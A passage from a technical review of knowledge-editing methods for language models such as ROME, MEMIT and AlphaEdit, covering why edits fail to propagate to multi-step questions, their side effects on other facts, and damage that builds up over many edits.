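| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The first row is the fair baseline for the others. GPT-J answered only two in five chain questions about facts it learned in training, so a low score alone doesn't show that an edit is artificial. But edited models did much worse. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in 84.6 per cent of the chains, yet it answered the chain question in only 7.4 per cent. For the real changes, it answered 0.3 per cent after ROME edits, compared with 34.3 per cent for the original facts before the edit.

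The gap between 40.5 and 7.4 per cent probably overstates how much better the model combines learned facts than edited ones. A model that has often read about the prime minister's wife could name her without combining two facts. This shortcut helps before the edit, but afterwards it still leads to the old answer, which is now wrong.

*MQuAKE* also introduces MeLLo, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in an outside memory. The model splits each question into smaller ones and gives a tentative answer to each. A search tool then finds the most relevant edit, and the model revises its answer if the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9 per cent of the chains with false edits and 85.9 per cent of those with real ones. MEMIT with written reasoning answered 11.8 and 4.8 per cent, respectively. With the edits for 3,000 chains in memory, MeLLo's figure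 for false edits fell to 14.2 per cent, still above MEMIT's 5.4 per cent. The method that propagated edits best in these tests therefore left every stored fact in place and changed only how the model arrived at an answer.

*MQuAKE* concludes that methods that change weights "hard code" new facts instead of integrating them. There are at least three more specific explanations. A new wording may produce a key that doesn't trigger the edit. The model may look up the fact in later layers that the edit didn't change. Or the new value may give the right answer only on prompts like the one used to compute it.

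### When the question misses the edit

An edit acts only on keys that resemble the one it was written for, so a two-step question may not trigger it. In an example from *MQuAKE*, the edit changes the head of government of "United Kingdom". The test question, who is married to the "British Prime Minister", doesn't include the name "United Kingdom". A wrong answer could mean that the model failed to combine two facts, or just that "British" didn't produce the edited key.

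Yan and colleagues, who measured how much keys vary, also tested whether correcting them helps. They added a small trained module between the key k and the edited matrix, which replaces k with

k̂ = g(k)·p(k) + k

where p(k) is a learned correction and g(k) is a gate that decides whether to apply it. Training moved the keys for different names and contexts of a subject towards the edited key, without using the new object. The edited matrix and the value it holds stayed the same, so any improvement comes from reaching the edit more often. The table shows how often LLaMA-2 7B gave the new object as its most probable answer, for 400 test facts. The names and passages in the last two columns were not used to train the module.

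| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Other name for the subject | Long unrelated passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 63.8% | 62.6% | 89.8% |
| ROME with corrected keys | 100.0% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 71.9% | 73.4% | 94.3% |
| MEMIT with corrected keys | 99.4% | 74.2% | 84.4% | 94.2% |

Mismatched keys cause some of the failures with other names. The module removed about a third of these failures for ROME, and about two-thirds when its training had included the names. In these cases the new fact was already stored, but the key produced by the question did not retrieve it.

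The same module removed fewer than one in ten of ROME's failures on reworded prompts. It may have corrected the keys imperfectly, so mismatched keys could still cause a larger share. But in "Marie Curie is known for discovering the element", the rewording comes after the name, so it can't change the key at "Curie" or the value that the edited layer returns there. If the model then gives the wrong answer, the cause must be what later layers do with that value or what they add from elsewhere.

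### When the model looks up the fact too late

An edit can also fail to affect the answer to a two-step question when the model identifies the right person. To complete "The element that Pierre Curie's wife discovered is", the model has to work out that the wife is Marie Curie before it can look up what she discovered. By then the computation may have passed the early MLP layers that ROME or MEMIT edited. Layers run in a fixed order, so an edited matrix can't act on a vector formed in a later layer.

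*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found this kind of timing problem in unedited models. The models worked out the intermediate entity first and began the second step only in later layers, which sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. To test this explanation, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between processed it again. For up to 66 per cent of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such "back-patch" produced the right answer. Some of these successes may have been luck, because a question counted as corrected if any one of many possible patches worked.

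In an edited model, a late second step could go wrong in two ways. If the later layers hold no link from Marie Curie to an element, the model may give an unrelated answer. If they hold a second copy of the old link, it will answer "radium". Counting the wrong answers that match the old object would distinguish these cases, which overall accuracy doesn't do. Back-patching the vector for Pierre's wife to before the edited layer could also help. If the model then answered "neon", the edit would be intact, but the second step would normally happen too late to use it.

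*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a study of GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, provides some evidence for late lookup. It calls MLP neurons "value neurons" if they directly raise the score of the final answer, and "query neurons" if they contribute by activating value neurons in later layers. (These are not the queries and values of attention heads.) In GPT-J, query neurons tended to activate one or two layers before value neurons. Switching off the top 100 query neurons lowered performance on two-step questions by 46 per cent in layer 16 and by 62 per cent in layer 18. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19. So the model apparently does a second round of lookup in MLP layers well above those that MEMIT edits in GPT-J.

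The effect of written reasoning in *MQuAKE* also fits this explanation. Once the model has written "Pierre Curie's wife is Marie Curie", her name is in the text, and the early layers process it like any other name. For false edits, written reasoning raised ROME's accuracy from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent but barely changed the unedited model's, so the gain was specific to edited facts. Still, that is only half the unedited model's accuracy, so late lookup can't be the only problem.

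Late lookup also doesn't explain failures on questions such as "The chemical symbol of the element that Marie Curie discovered is", because her name is in the prompt and can trigger the edit at the usual layer. The later layers then need a vector from which they can look up neon's symbol, but ROME computed its value only to make the model output the word "neon". A vector that directly raises the score of this word would pass ROME's own test but be useless for looking up the symbol. RippleEdits helps distinguish these causes because it scores the two kinds of two-step question separately. Failures on the wife question suggest late lookup, while failures on the symbol question suggest a value that works only as an answer.

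### When the edit changes only one kind of answer

Most editing benchmarks ask for a short completion of a prompt much like the edited one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) introduces QAEdit, a set of questions from mainstream question-answering tests, to test edits under ordinary conditions. The researchers select questions that a model gets wrong, edit in the right answers, and evaluate the edited model with a standard tool. This evaluation can differ from the usual editing tests in the input, how the model generates its answer, where the answer is cut off, and how it is scored.

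The generation step matters a great deal. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one. If the new answer is "John Russell Hind", a model that would have started with another name can still predict "Russell" once the test has supplied "John". In normal use, the model would continue from its own incorrect first name.

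*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* measures the difference with 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. It also gives the model the edited question with the old and new objects as options, sometimes with an option to say it is uncertain. The paper calls an edit surface compliance if the model writes the new object in a free answer but doesn't choose it from the options. The table compares AlphaEdit with two editors from another family: RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to produce weight changes, and UltraEdit, which needs no training.

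| Editor | Edited question, teacher forcing | Edited question, free generation | Reworded question, free generation | New object chosen from options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 16.3% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 67.8% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 64.8% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 49.2% | 37.3% |

Teacher forcing overstated the success of all three editors by 18 to 31 percentage points. The editors differ in the last column. After RLEdit, the model wrote the new object in 72.5 per cent of cases but chose it in only 41.9 per cent, not far above the unedited model. This weakness was not visible in the probabilities, since on the edited question RLEdit had made the new object about 3,500 times as probable as the old one (geometric mean). An edit can therefore have a very strong effect on one kind of prompt and almost none on another, as one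 would expect if it had changed an answer and not the fact behind it.

AlphaEdit doesn't fit this pattern, because the model chose the new object in multiple choice about as often as it wrote it in free generation. This result suggests that surface compliance is limited to some editors, although *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* describes it as pervasive. It also counts against the prediction from Elhelo and colleagues' work that an edit aimed at one format should leave the fact intact in others. Guo and colleagues' edits to lookup layers also carried over to multiple choice. AlphaEdit changes MLP layers at the subject's name, before the model has read the options, so the model can use the same edited vector in both formats.

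An edited model might also fail the multiple-choice test because editing made it worse at choosing among options in general, even if it had stored the new fact. RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model choose "uncertain" more often, which the paper takes as a sign that they had damaged it. To distinguish between the two explanations, one would need to test the edited model on multiple-choice questions about unedited facts that it could still write out.

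*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* also adds passages to the prompt. The AlphaEdit model chose the new object in 79.4 per cent of cases without a passage, but in only 5.9 per cent when a passage supported the old object. The paper treats such sensitivity as evidence that editors disturb the old memory without overwriting it. But passages override facts learned in training almost as easily. The unedited model chose the new object in 33.7 per cent of cases without a passage and in 88.5 per cent when a passage supported it. A fact is therefore not necessarily stored in an unusual way just because a passage can override it.

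A further experiment edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the new objects, then to a different set of false ones, and then back to the first set. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended object 79.4 per cent of the time after the first round, 56.6 per cent after the second and 56.8 per cent after the third. The paper infers that earlier edits leave residues that interfere with later ones. That is plausible because AlphaEdit adds each change to the last, but by the end of the third round the model had also undergone 3,000 edits. Editing 2,000 unrelated facts first and then these 1,000 once would show how much of the decline comes from editing the same facts again.

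### Editors aimed at reasoning

Several newer methods are meant to improve propagation by changing more of the path from question to answer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier one, IFMET, which edits both shallow and deep layers. It is based on the assumption that shallow layers hold the facts for subjects named in a question, while deep layers handle subjects the model has to work out.

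Yang and colleagues' method, ACE, works on a similar principle. It ranks MLP layers by their query and value neurons, then uses multi-step prompts to edit the highest-ranked layers of each kind with a ROME-like update, but doesn't change attention. The tests used a subset of *MQuAKE* on which the unedited models answered over 98 per cent of questions correctly. After editing with ACE, accuracy was 46.5 per cent in GPT-J and 58.2 per cent in Qwen3-8B, averaged over questions with different numbers of edits. The next-best editors were MEMIT in GPT-J, at 38.6 per cent, and ROME in Qwen3-8B, at 28.8 per cent.

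These averages hide an exception. In GPT-J, when only one fact in the chain had changed, MEMIT scored 64.3 per cent and ACE 45.3 per cent. ACE's advantage there came from chains with several edits, in which the model is more likely to need an edited fact in a later step. When Yang and colleagues left out the two most important value layers, ACE's average in GPT-J fell to 34.0 per cent, below MEMIT's. Leaving out the three most important query layers lowered it to 38.8 per cent, about the same as MEMIT's. (The exact positions of the layers are doubtful, because the paper puts GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, and the model has only 28 layers.)

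ACE is the best evidence here that an edit needs to change more of the places where a fact is stored. It leaves the attention weights unchanged and improves results by editing additional MLP layers, as one would expect if later layers held another copy of the fact. But ACE also uses multi-step prompts to compute its edits, while ROME uses only a simple statement, so part of ACE's gain may come from using prompts that resemble the test questions.

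Such preparation is central to CaKE. According to Zhao and colleagues, it generates text in which longer chains of reasoning use the new fact, and fine-tunes the model on it. This is a small-scale form of synthetic-text training. GPT-2 Large answered 35.0 per cent of *MQuAKE*'s questions after editing with CaKE, compared with 15.0 per cent with ROME and 24.1 per cent with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. For GPT-J, the figures were 56.3, 23.2 and 9.8 per cent.

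Such gains are ambiguous. Training text about the Curie edit might include the statement that the element she discovered has the symbol "Ne". The model could then store this as a separate fact and answer the question about the symbol without using the edited link. To find out whether the model had learned to use the link, one would have to ask about consequences that are not in the training text, such as the element's group in the periodic table.

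Zhao and colleagues' own method, MCircKE, doesn't need text of this kind. It first builds a multi-step question from the original facts and a matching one about a different person. For example, it compares a question about the head of state of the country Fernando Santos is a citizen of with the same question about Lionel Messi. Each connection e between two components of the model then receives a score:

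score(e) = (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average gradient

where x is the signal that the connection carries for each of the two questions, and the gradient measures how a small change in that signal affects the answer. The average runs over steps between the two inputs. MCircKE keeps the connections with the largest scores (4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large) and trains small additions to the weight matrices that they involve, including those of attention heads. The training itself uses only the single edited fact.

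MCircKE answered 50.4 per cent of the questions in GPT-2 Large, well ahead of CaKE. In GPT-J its lead was much smaller, at 59.3 against 56.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also compared different choices of weights on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large:

| Weights open to training | Single facts | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| All MLP layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
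| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| Connections chosen by MCircKE | 73.2% | 67.7% |

They conclude that an edit must update both the stored fact and the routing that carries it into later steps. The second row partly supports this. With only its MLP layers trained, the model did less than half as well on multi-step questions as on single facts, whereas with MCircKE it did nearly as well on multi-step questions as on single facts.

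But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate storage from routing. The MLP layers include late ones that help with extraction, and Geva and colleagues found that attention heads in GPT-2 can also store facts. Changing an attention head could therefore rewrite another copy of the fact or alter how the model retrieves it. Leaving attention unchanged is also unlikely to be the only problem with MLP edits, because training the whole model changes both and still scored 28 points below MCircKE. Choosing the right weights evidently mattered more than including attention.

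Across 200 cases in GPT-2 Large, the components that MCircKE selected for different questions overlapped far more than random sets of the same size. Weights that matter to many unrelated questions are more likely to belong to a general retrieval mechanism than to hold one particular fact. If the shared weights do belong to such a mechanism, training them on the Curie edit would change retrieval, at least partly.

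If an edit changed a mechanism that the model uses to retrieve facts in general, it should also affect how the model answers multi-step questions about other people. Zhao and colleagues found shifts of only 0.10 and 0.24 percentage points on two broad tests of knowledge and common sense, but neither test focuses on such questions. They also made only one edit at a time and acknowledge that many edits might interfere with each other in shared attention heads.

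MCircKE also requires the relevant chain of facts in advance, because it uses that chain to build the question for selecting the weights. For the Curie edit, it could select weights with the question about the chemical symbol. One could then ask the edited model about the element's group, or about the discovery made by Pierre Curie's wife. If those answers changed as well, the new link would be available to questions not used in the edit. If only the symbol changed, MCircKE would have repaired only one way of retrieving the fact.

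## Side effects on other facts and abilities

An edit can also change answers that it should not affect. After an edit about Marie Curie, a model may give wrong answers about Pierre Curie, or about someone with no connection to either. These errors can help distinguish a change in storage from a change in retrieval, because the two should cause errors on different prompts.

### Which prompts each cause should damage

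Changing what is stored about Marie also affects answers about Pierre if a question about him produces a key that overlaps with hers. The damage should grow with the similarity between the two keys, whether or not the prompt mentions Marie.

Even if no keys overlap, the edited vector at Marie's name may affect later layers abnormally, for example by attracting too much attention. If so, the model should make mistakes when her name is in the prompt, even if the question is about somebody else.

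| Prompt | If Pierre's key overlaps with Marie's | If later layers respond abnormally to Marie's edited vector |
|---|---|---|
| The element that Pierre Curie discovered is | Wrong | Right |
| Barack Obama was born in | Right | Right |
| Marie Curie was a physicist. Barack Obama was born in | Right | Wrong |

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how much the keys of 128 CounterFact subjects overlap in every layer of 11 models. They calculated what share of a change written for one subject would reach each of the others. Most shares were close to zero, but every layer had exceptions. Overlap was lower in larger models and higher in later layers. In the first layer of GPT-J, the share was 100 per cent for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that changed one man's native language to French should also change the other's.

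Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs overlap because the subjects are closely related. But Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also overlapped completely, and the names in each pair end in the same characters. A key in the first layer may reflect little more than the last token of the name. ROME and MEMIT usually edit later layers, where the model has had more layers in which to combine the tokens.

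### Neighbouring facts, with and without the edited subject

CounterFact tests for leakage with neighbourhood prompts. If an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, Meng and colleagues select other people whose mother tongue is French, such as Montesquieu. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about these people for which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English". Because the prompts don't name Darrieux, the test can detect leakage between keys but not errors that her name triggers. It may also miss some leakage, because the researchers choose neighbours by shared facts and not by how much their keys overlap.

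Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test stricter by stating the edited fact before each question. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They called this version CounterFact+ and tested one edit at a time.

| Model | Editing method | Ordinary neighbourhood score | Score with the edited fact in the prompt | Fall in points |
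|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78% | 52% | 26 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 71% | 38% | 33 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% | 62 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 45 |
| GPT-J | None | 83% | 63% | 20 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 |

The unedited models also did worse with the added sentence, probably because it contains the wrong answer and models tend to repeat recent words. But scores fell further after ROME, by an additional 36 points in GPT-2 XL and 26 points in GPT-J. On the ordinary test, ROME and MEMIT lowered scores by at most 4 points. So after a single edit, most of the measured damage depends on having the edited fact in the prompt, and little of it comes from overlapping keys.

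This fits the retrieval explanation, but the added sentence names both Darrieux and the new object, so editing may have made the model more likely to copy "English" from the prompt. A sentence that mentioned her without naming a language would separate the two effects. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give an example of this kind. They edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome, and mentioning the Louvre then made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican".

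The neighbourhood score misses changes to words like "Vatican" because it compares only two answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the full predictions of the edited and unedited models. In GPT-J, adding the sentence made this divergence about 5 times as large after ROME and 11 times as large after MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large after fine-tuning. Both models were given the same sentence, so the usual tendency to repeat words can't alone explain the increase.

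Wang and colleagues reduced such errors by restoring the unedited model's attention weights, so a change in attention is at least part of the cause. An unusually large stored value could also cause them, even if later layers read it normally.

### Collapse after a single edit

Some edits do far more damage. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to edit the facts in CounterFact one at a time, starting from the original model each time. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 1,000. Edits to 77 facts collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B, in each case less than half a per cent of the nearly 22,000 facts in the dataset. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to more than 184,000 and reduced its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage from 61 per cent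 to zero.

A specificity test, which checks whether an edit leaves unrelated answers alone, can miss severe damage to a model. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The model got a perfect specificity score, but its perplexity rose to 6,275 and its accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 71 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. Another edit, about Vanderbilt University, scored zero for specificity but hardly affected perplexity or accuracy on the common-sense test.

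*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), by the same researchers, Yang, Sun and colleagues, traced these collapses mainly to an error in ROME's code. The divisor in ROME's formula, k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, contains the averaged key twice, but the code used the unprefixed key in one of the two places. The two keys are usually similar, but they differ greatly when the subject is the first token in the prompt, which can bring the divisor close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the divisor averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits, so the weight changes were hundreds of times too large.

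Using the averaged key throughout lowered the worst perplexity in GPT-2 XL from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 before editing. Only 5 per cent of these edits succeeded at first, because the test prompts still began with the subject, but all of them succeeded once the researchers put random text before the subject. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also provides corrected code. Sudden collapse after one ROME edit is therefore weak evidence about how models store facts.

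### Damage that builds up over many edits

A modest number of edits to ordinary facts may do little harm. When Yang and colleagues made 107 such edits to Llama 2 with ROME, perplexity rose only from 37.3 to 37.5, and scores on six general tests fell slightly. With MEMIT, however, perplexity rose to about 100.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 edits with ROME and 2,000 with MEMIT. In GPT-J, almost all new ROME edits succeeded at first, but the neighbourhood score kept falling and the model gradually lost earlier edits. After 100 to 1,000 edits, new edits began to fail, and the model lost most of the earlier ones and its ability to do general tasks. MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 edits and lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

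The sudden breaks with ROME came from individual edits that ruined the model even if Gupta and colleagues made them first, which fits the coding error. The gradual losses need another explanation. No two edits concerned the same subject, so leakage between keys is a good candidate. If rᵢ is the change that edit i makes at its own key and gᵢ the vector that determines where it leaks, the value returned for another key k has shifted after n edits by

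(g₁ᵀk)r₁ + (g₂ᵀk)r₂ + … + (gₙᵀk)rₙ

Only later edits interfere with an edited fact, so the earliest edits should be affected most. Hu and colleagues argue that the total interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. But they also found that overlaps average about zero, so positive and negative terms may partly cancel and slow this growth.

Making many edits can also worsen a model's answers to prompts that share neither a key nor a subject with any of the edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norm of an edited matrix, which measures the overall size of its weights, grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. Gupta and colleagues argue that this growth gives the edited layers more influence over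 the output and lets them override information from the rest of the model. If so, the edits change the balance between layers for every prompt as well as replacing stored facts.

How this growth affects the activations is less clear. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the vectors after the edited layers became smaller as the edited matrix grew. The edited layers may still have supplied a larger share of those vectors.

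Part of the problem is that the search for a new value goes too far. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit gave edited facts an average probability of 98 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for facts the model had learned in training. Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new object became the most probable answer, which brought the average for edited facts down to 39 per cent as well. In Llama 3, after 10,000 edits, the change had these effects on AlphaEdit:

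| Measure | Ordinary search | Search stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers new object, edited prompt | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Prefers new object, rephrased prompt | 63.4% | 82.1% |
| Neighbourhood score | 52.9% | 56.5% |

Edits can work without being as excessively strong as they usually are, and weaker edits lasted better. However, the neighbourhood score stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Gupta and colleagues' full method, ENCORE, also penalises growth in the weights. They report no loss of performance on six general tasks after 10,000 edits.

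### Why making edits together does less damage

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared edits made one after another with edits computed in a single batch. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, and the model lost edited facts and general ability. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

Their explanation concerns how quickly the total weight change can grow:

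- Sequential MEMIT ignores earlier edits when it computes a new one. If each edit can add a change of up to some fixed size, the total after t edits can grow in proportion to t.
- AlphaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix it inverts. This matrix grows with t, so the t-th change shrinks roughly as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like log t.
- Batch editing applies MEMIT's formula, RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, once to all the edits, with R measured from the original weights. Both RK₁ᵀ and K₁K₁ᵀ grow in proportion to t, so the total change stays bounded.

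Liu and colleagues also derive a method that processes edits one at a time and matches the batch solution after each, apart from rounding errors. Their growth rates are upper limits that assume a fixed maximum size for the change each edit requires. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts exponential growth for a simplified version of ROME. The two results need not conflict, because growth can compound if larger weights lead to larger edits.

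The success of batch editing counts against Hu and colleagues' claim that overlapping keys are the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Batch editing fits 10,000 edits with the same kind of overlapping keys into matrices of the same size, but it accounts for all the overlaps at once, so overlap may be necessary for the damage but isn't sufficient. Another remedy, REVIVE, protects the strongest directions in the weight matrix. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that REVIVE limited norm growth, and extends the tests to 20,000 sequential edits in Llama 3.

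### General abilities and a retrieval baseline

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. It arranged facts in a hierarchy from broad concepts to specific details. Edits, especially those to broad concepts, often changed related facts that should have stayed the same. With more examples, edited answers increasingly contradicted other things the model knew. Edits also made the models less reliable on questions from other fields.

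An edit to a broad concept may spread to more specific questions because they contain the edited name, as in CounterFact+, rather than because of overlapping keys. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a question about what the DNA double helix is and a more specific one about when scientists discovered it both mention the double helix.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared weight editing with SCR, a method that retrieves relevant new facts and supplies them as context. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after a full dataset of edits, and checked some results on two larger models. A language model judged freely written answers. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, after sequential editing on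 a question-answering dataset.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Questions that depend on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Ren and colleagues define the score for unrelated questions as how often an edited model agrees with the original, so the unedited model should score 100. It scores 15.5, so the figures probably count correct answers instead. If so, AlphaEdit lost about half of the correct answers, which is serious but much less than a score of 8 would mean under the stated definition. AlphaEdit's score of 8.38 on unrelated questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where it scored 69.49 on the edited questions, needs the same caution.

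In Ren and colleagues' tests, the damage to reasoning depended on the editing method. ROME lost 2.7 points on average after 10 edits and nearly its whole score after 100, while MEND scored zero after 10. AlphaEdit stayed close to the unedited model even after 100 edits and improved slightly on some tests, which is an important exception to their conclusion that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. AlphaEdit did damage factual answers, so a single score for side effects would hide the difference between its effects on facts and on reasoning.

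Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If they normally vary by 0.001 in some direction, an edit that adds 0.01 there is small in absolute terms but ten times the usual variation, and later layers may respond badly. In sequential MEMIT and ROME edits, changes that were larger relative to the usual variation were associated with worse scores on most measures, while for AlphaEdit the relationship was not significant. Both the changes and the errors tend to increase with the number of edits, so the correlation doesn't establish that the changes cause the errors. They call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

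SCR changed no weights, so it kept the unedited model's score on unrelated questions but also left every old fact in place. A weight edit could likewise add a narrow override for questions about Curie, pass every specificity test and leave the link to radium intact. Ren and colleagues saw signs that old facts survived in edited reasoning models, which could produce the correct next token but often returned to outdated information as they reasoned.

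## Models trained on synthetic facts or given a separate memory

When an old fact resurfaces in an edited model, the cause is hard to trace because nobody knows exactly what a pretrained model was trained on or where it stores a given fact. Researchers who train a small model from scratch on invented facts know what was in its training data, and if they give the model a separate memory for those facts, they also know much more about where the facts are stored. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses fictional biographies and points out another advantage of invented facts. None of the facts in its data follows from the others, so a model can answer correctly only by recalling a fact, not by reasoning its way to it.

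### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They generated a six-sentence biography of each person and trained GPT-2-style transformers only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people ("Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?") and tested it on the other half, whose attributes it had seen only in the biographies.

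With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute over 99 per cent of the time, but they answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. Larger models and longer training didn't help. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6 per cent.

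To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes from the final layer at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, accuracy for the employer was about 2 per cent until the word just before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100 per cent. After varied training, accuracy was nearly 100 per cent from the first point tested, before the text had given any of the attributes.

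So the first model had linked a run of earlier details (born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT), rather than Anya herself, to Meta Platforms. The weights contain her employer, but under a key that a question about Anya without those details doesn't produce, so the failure isn't one of retrieval alone. Frontier models also encode facts that they can't recall, possibly for other reasons.

Allen-Zhu and Li didn't edit their models, but their result suggests how an edit could go wrong. ROME writes its new value to the key for the subject's name. If a model links Anya's employer to the preceding sentences in her biography, the edit would add a link from her name to the new employer without changing the old link. The model might then name the new employer when asked, but still give the old one when reciting her biography.

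Other people's biographies also affect where a model stores a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, while everyone else still had one. Accuracy for the others rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although the text about them was the same and the fine-tuning used only questions about celebrities. The classifiers showed that the model now linked the others' attributes more directly to their names. Adding general text instead of celebrity biographies didn't have this effect.

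### Editing facts that depend on each other

The biographies consist mostly of independent facts, but many real facts constrain each other. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* describes edits to facts about 2,048 entities arranged in three random circular orders. Each of the 24 relations identifies the entity one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from a given entity in one of the orders. If an edit changes an entity's neighbour, several other facts should change too.

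The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations. Before any edit, it recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts it had seen, depending on the order, and did about as well on relations it had to infer from their opposites. The model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring that matched the circular order.

ROME edits often damaged this structure badly. Correcting a fact the model had wrong lowered its recall by about 22 percentage points on average. Recall fell as much for the two orders the edit did not concern as for the one it did. False edits did more damage the farther the new object was from the old one. Recall fell by about 2 points when the two objects were neighbours, 67 when they were two places apart and 75 to 77 when they were three places apart.

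To measure the distortion, the researchers computed the distances between the vectors for every pair of entities, before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Each D is a table of these distances. The average R was 1.8 for false edits to a neighbouring entity and about 28 for edits to an entity four places away. Across the corrective edits, R correlated closely with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). The paper calls the distortion "representation shattering" and treats it as the likely cause of the errors, but does not claim to have proved this.

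A simpler explanation is that the size of the edit may cause both the distortion and the errors. A longer move probably requires a larger change r in ROME's formula, and the unintended change in the output for another key k, r(gᵀk), grows in proportion to r. Contradictions between the new fact and its neighbours can't be the whole explanation, because corrective edits remove a contradiction and still do damage.

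A check on Llama 3 8B Instruct found a milder version of the same result. The researchers used MEMIT to make the model miscount months, for example by placing August, July or June eight months after January. The larger the error, the more the edit distorted the ring of months and lowered the model's score on a reasoning test. If models do store related facts as positions in a common shape, an edit can't cleanly replace one fact in isolation. It would have to move the entity within that shape, which would change every fact that depends on its position.

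### A memory with known addresses

An edit should be easier to interpret if the model stores each fact in one place and always reads it from there. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026; not the Niu who re-examined knowledge neurons) built small transformers that come close to this. "Grokking" means generalisation that appears long after a model has memorised its training data. Niu trained them on an invented knowledge graph with 2,000 entities and about 40,000 facts.

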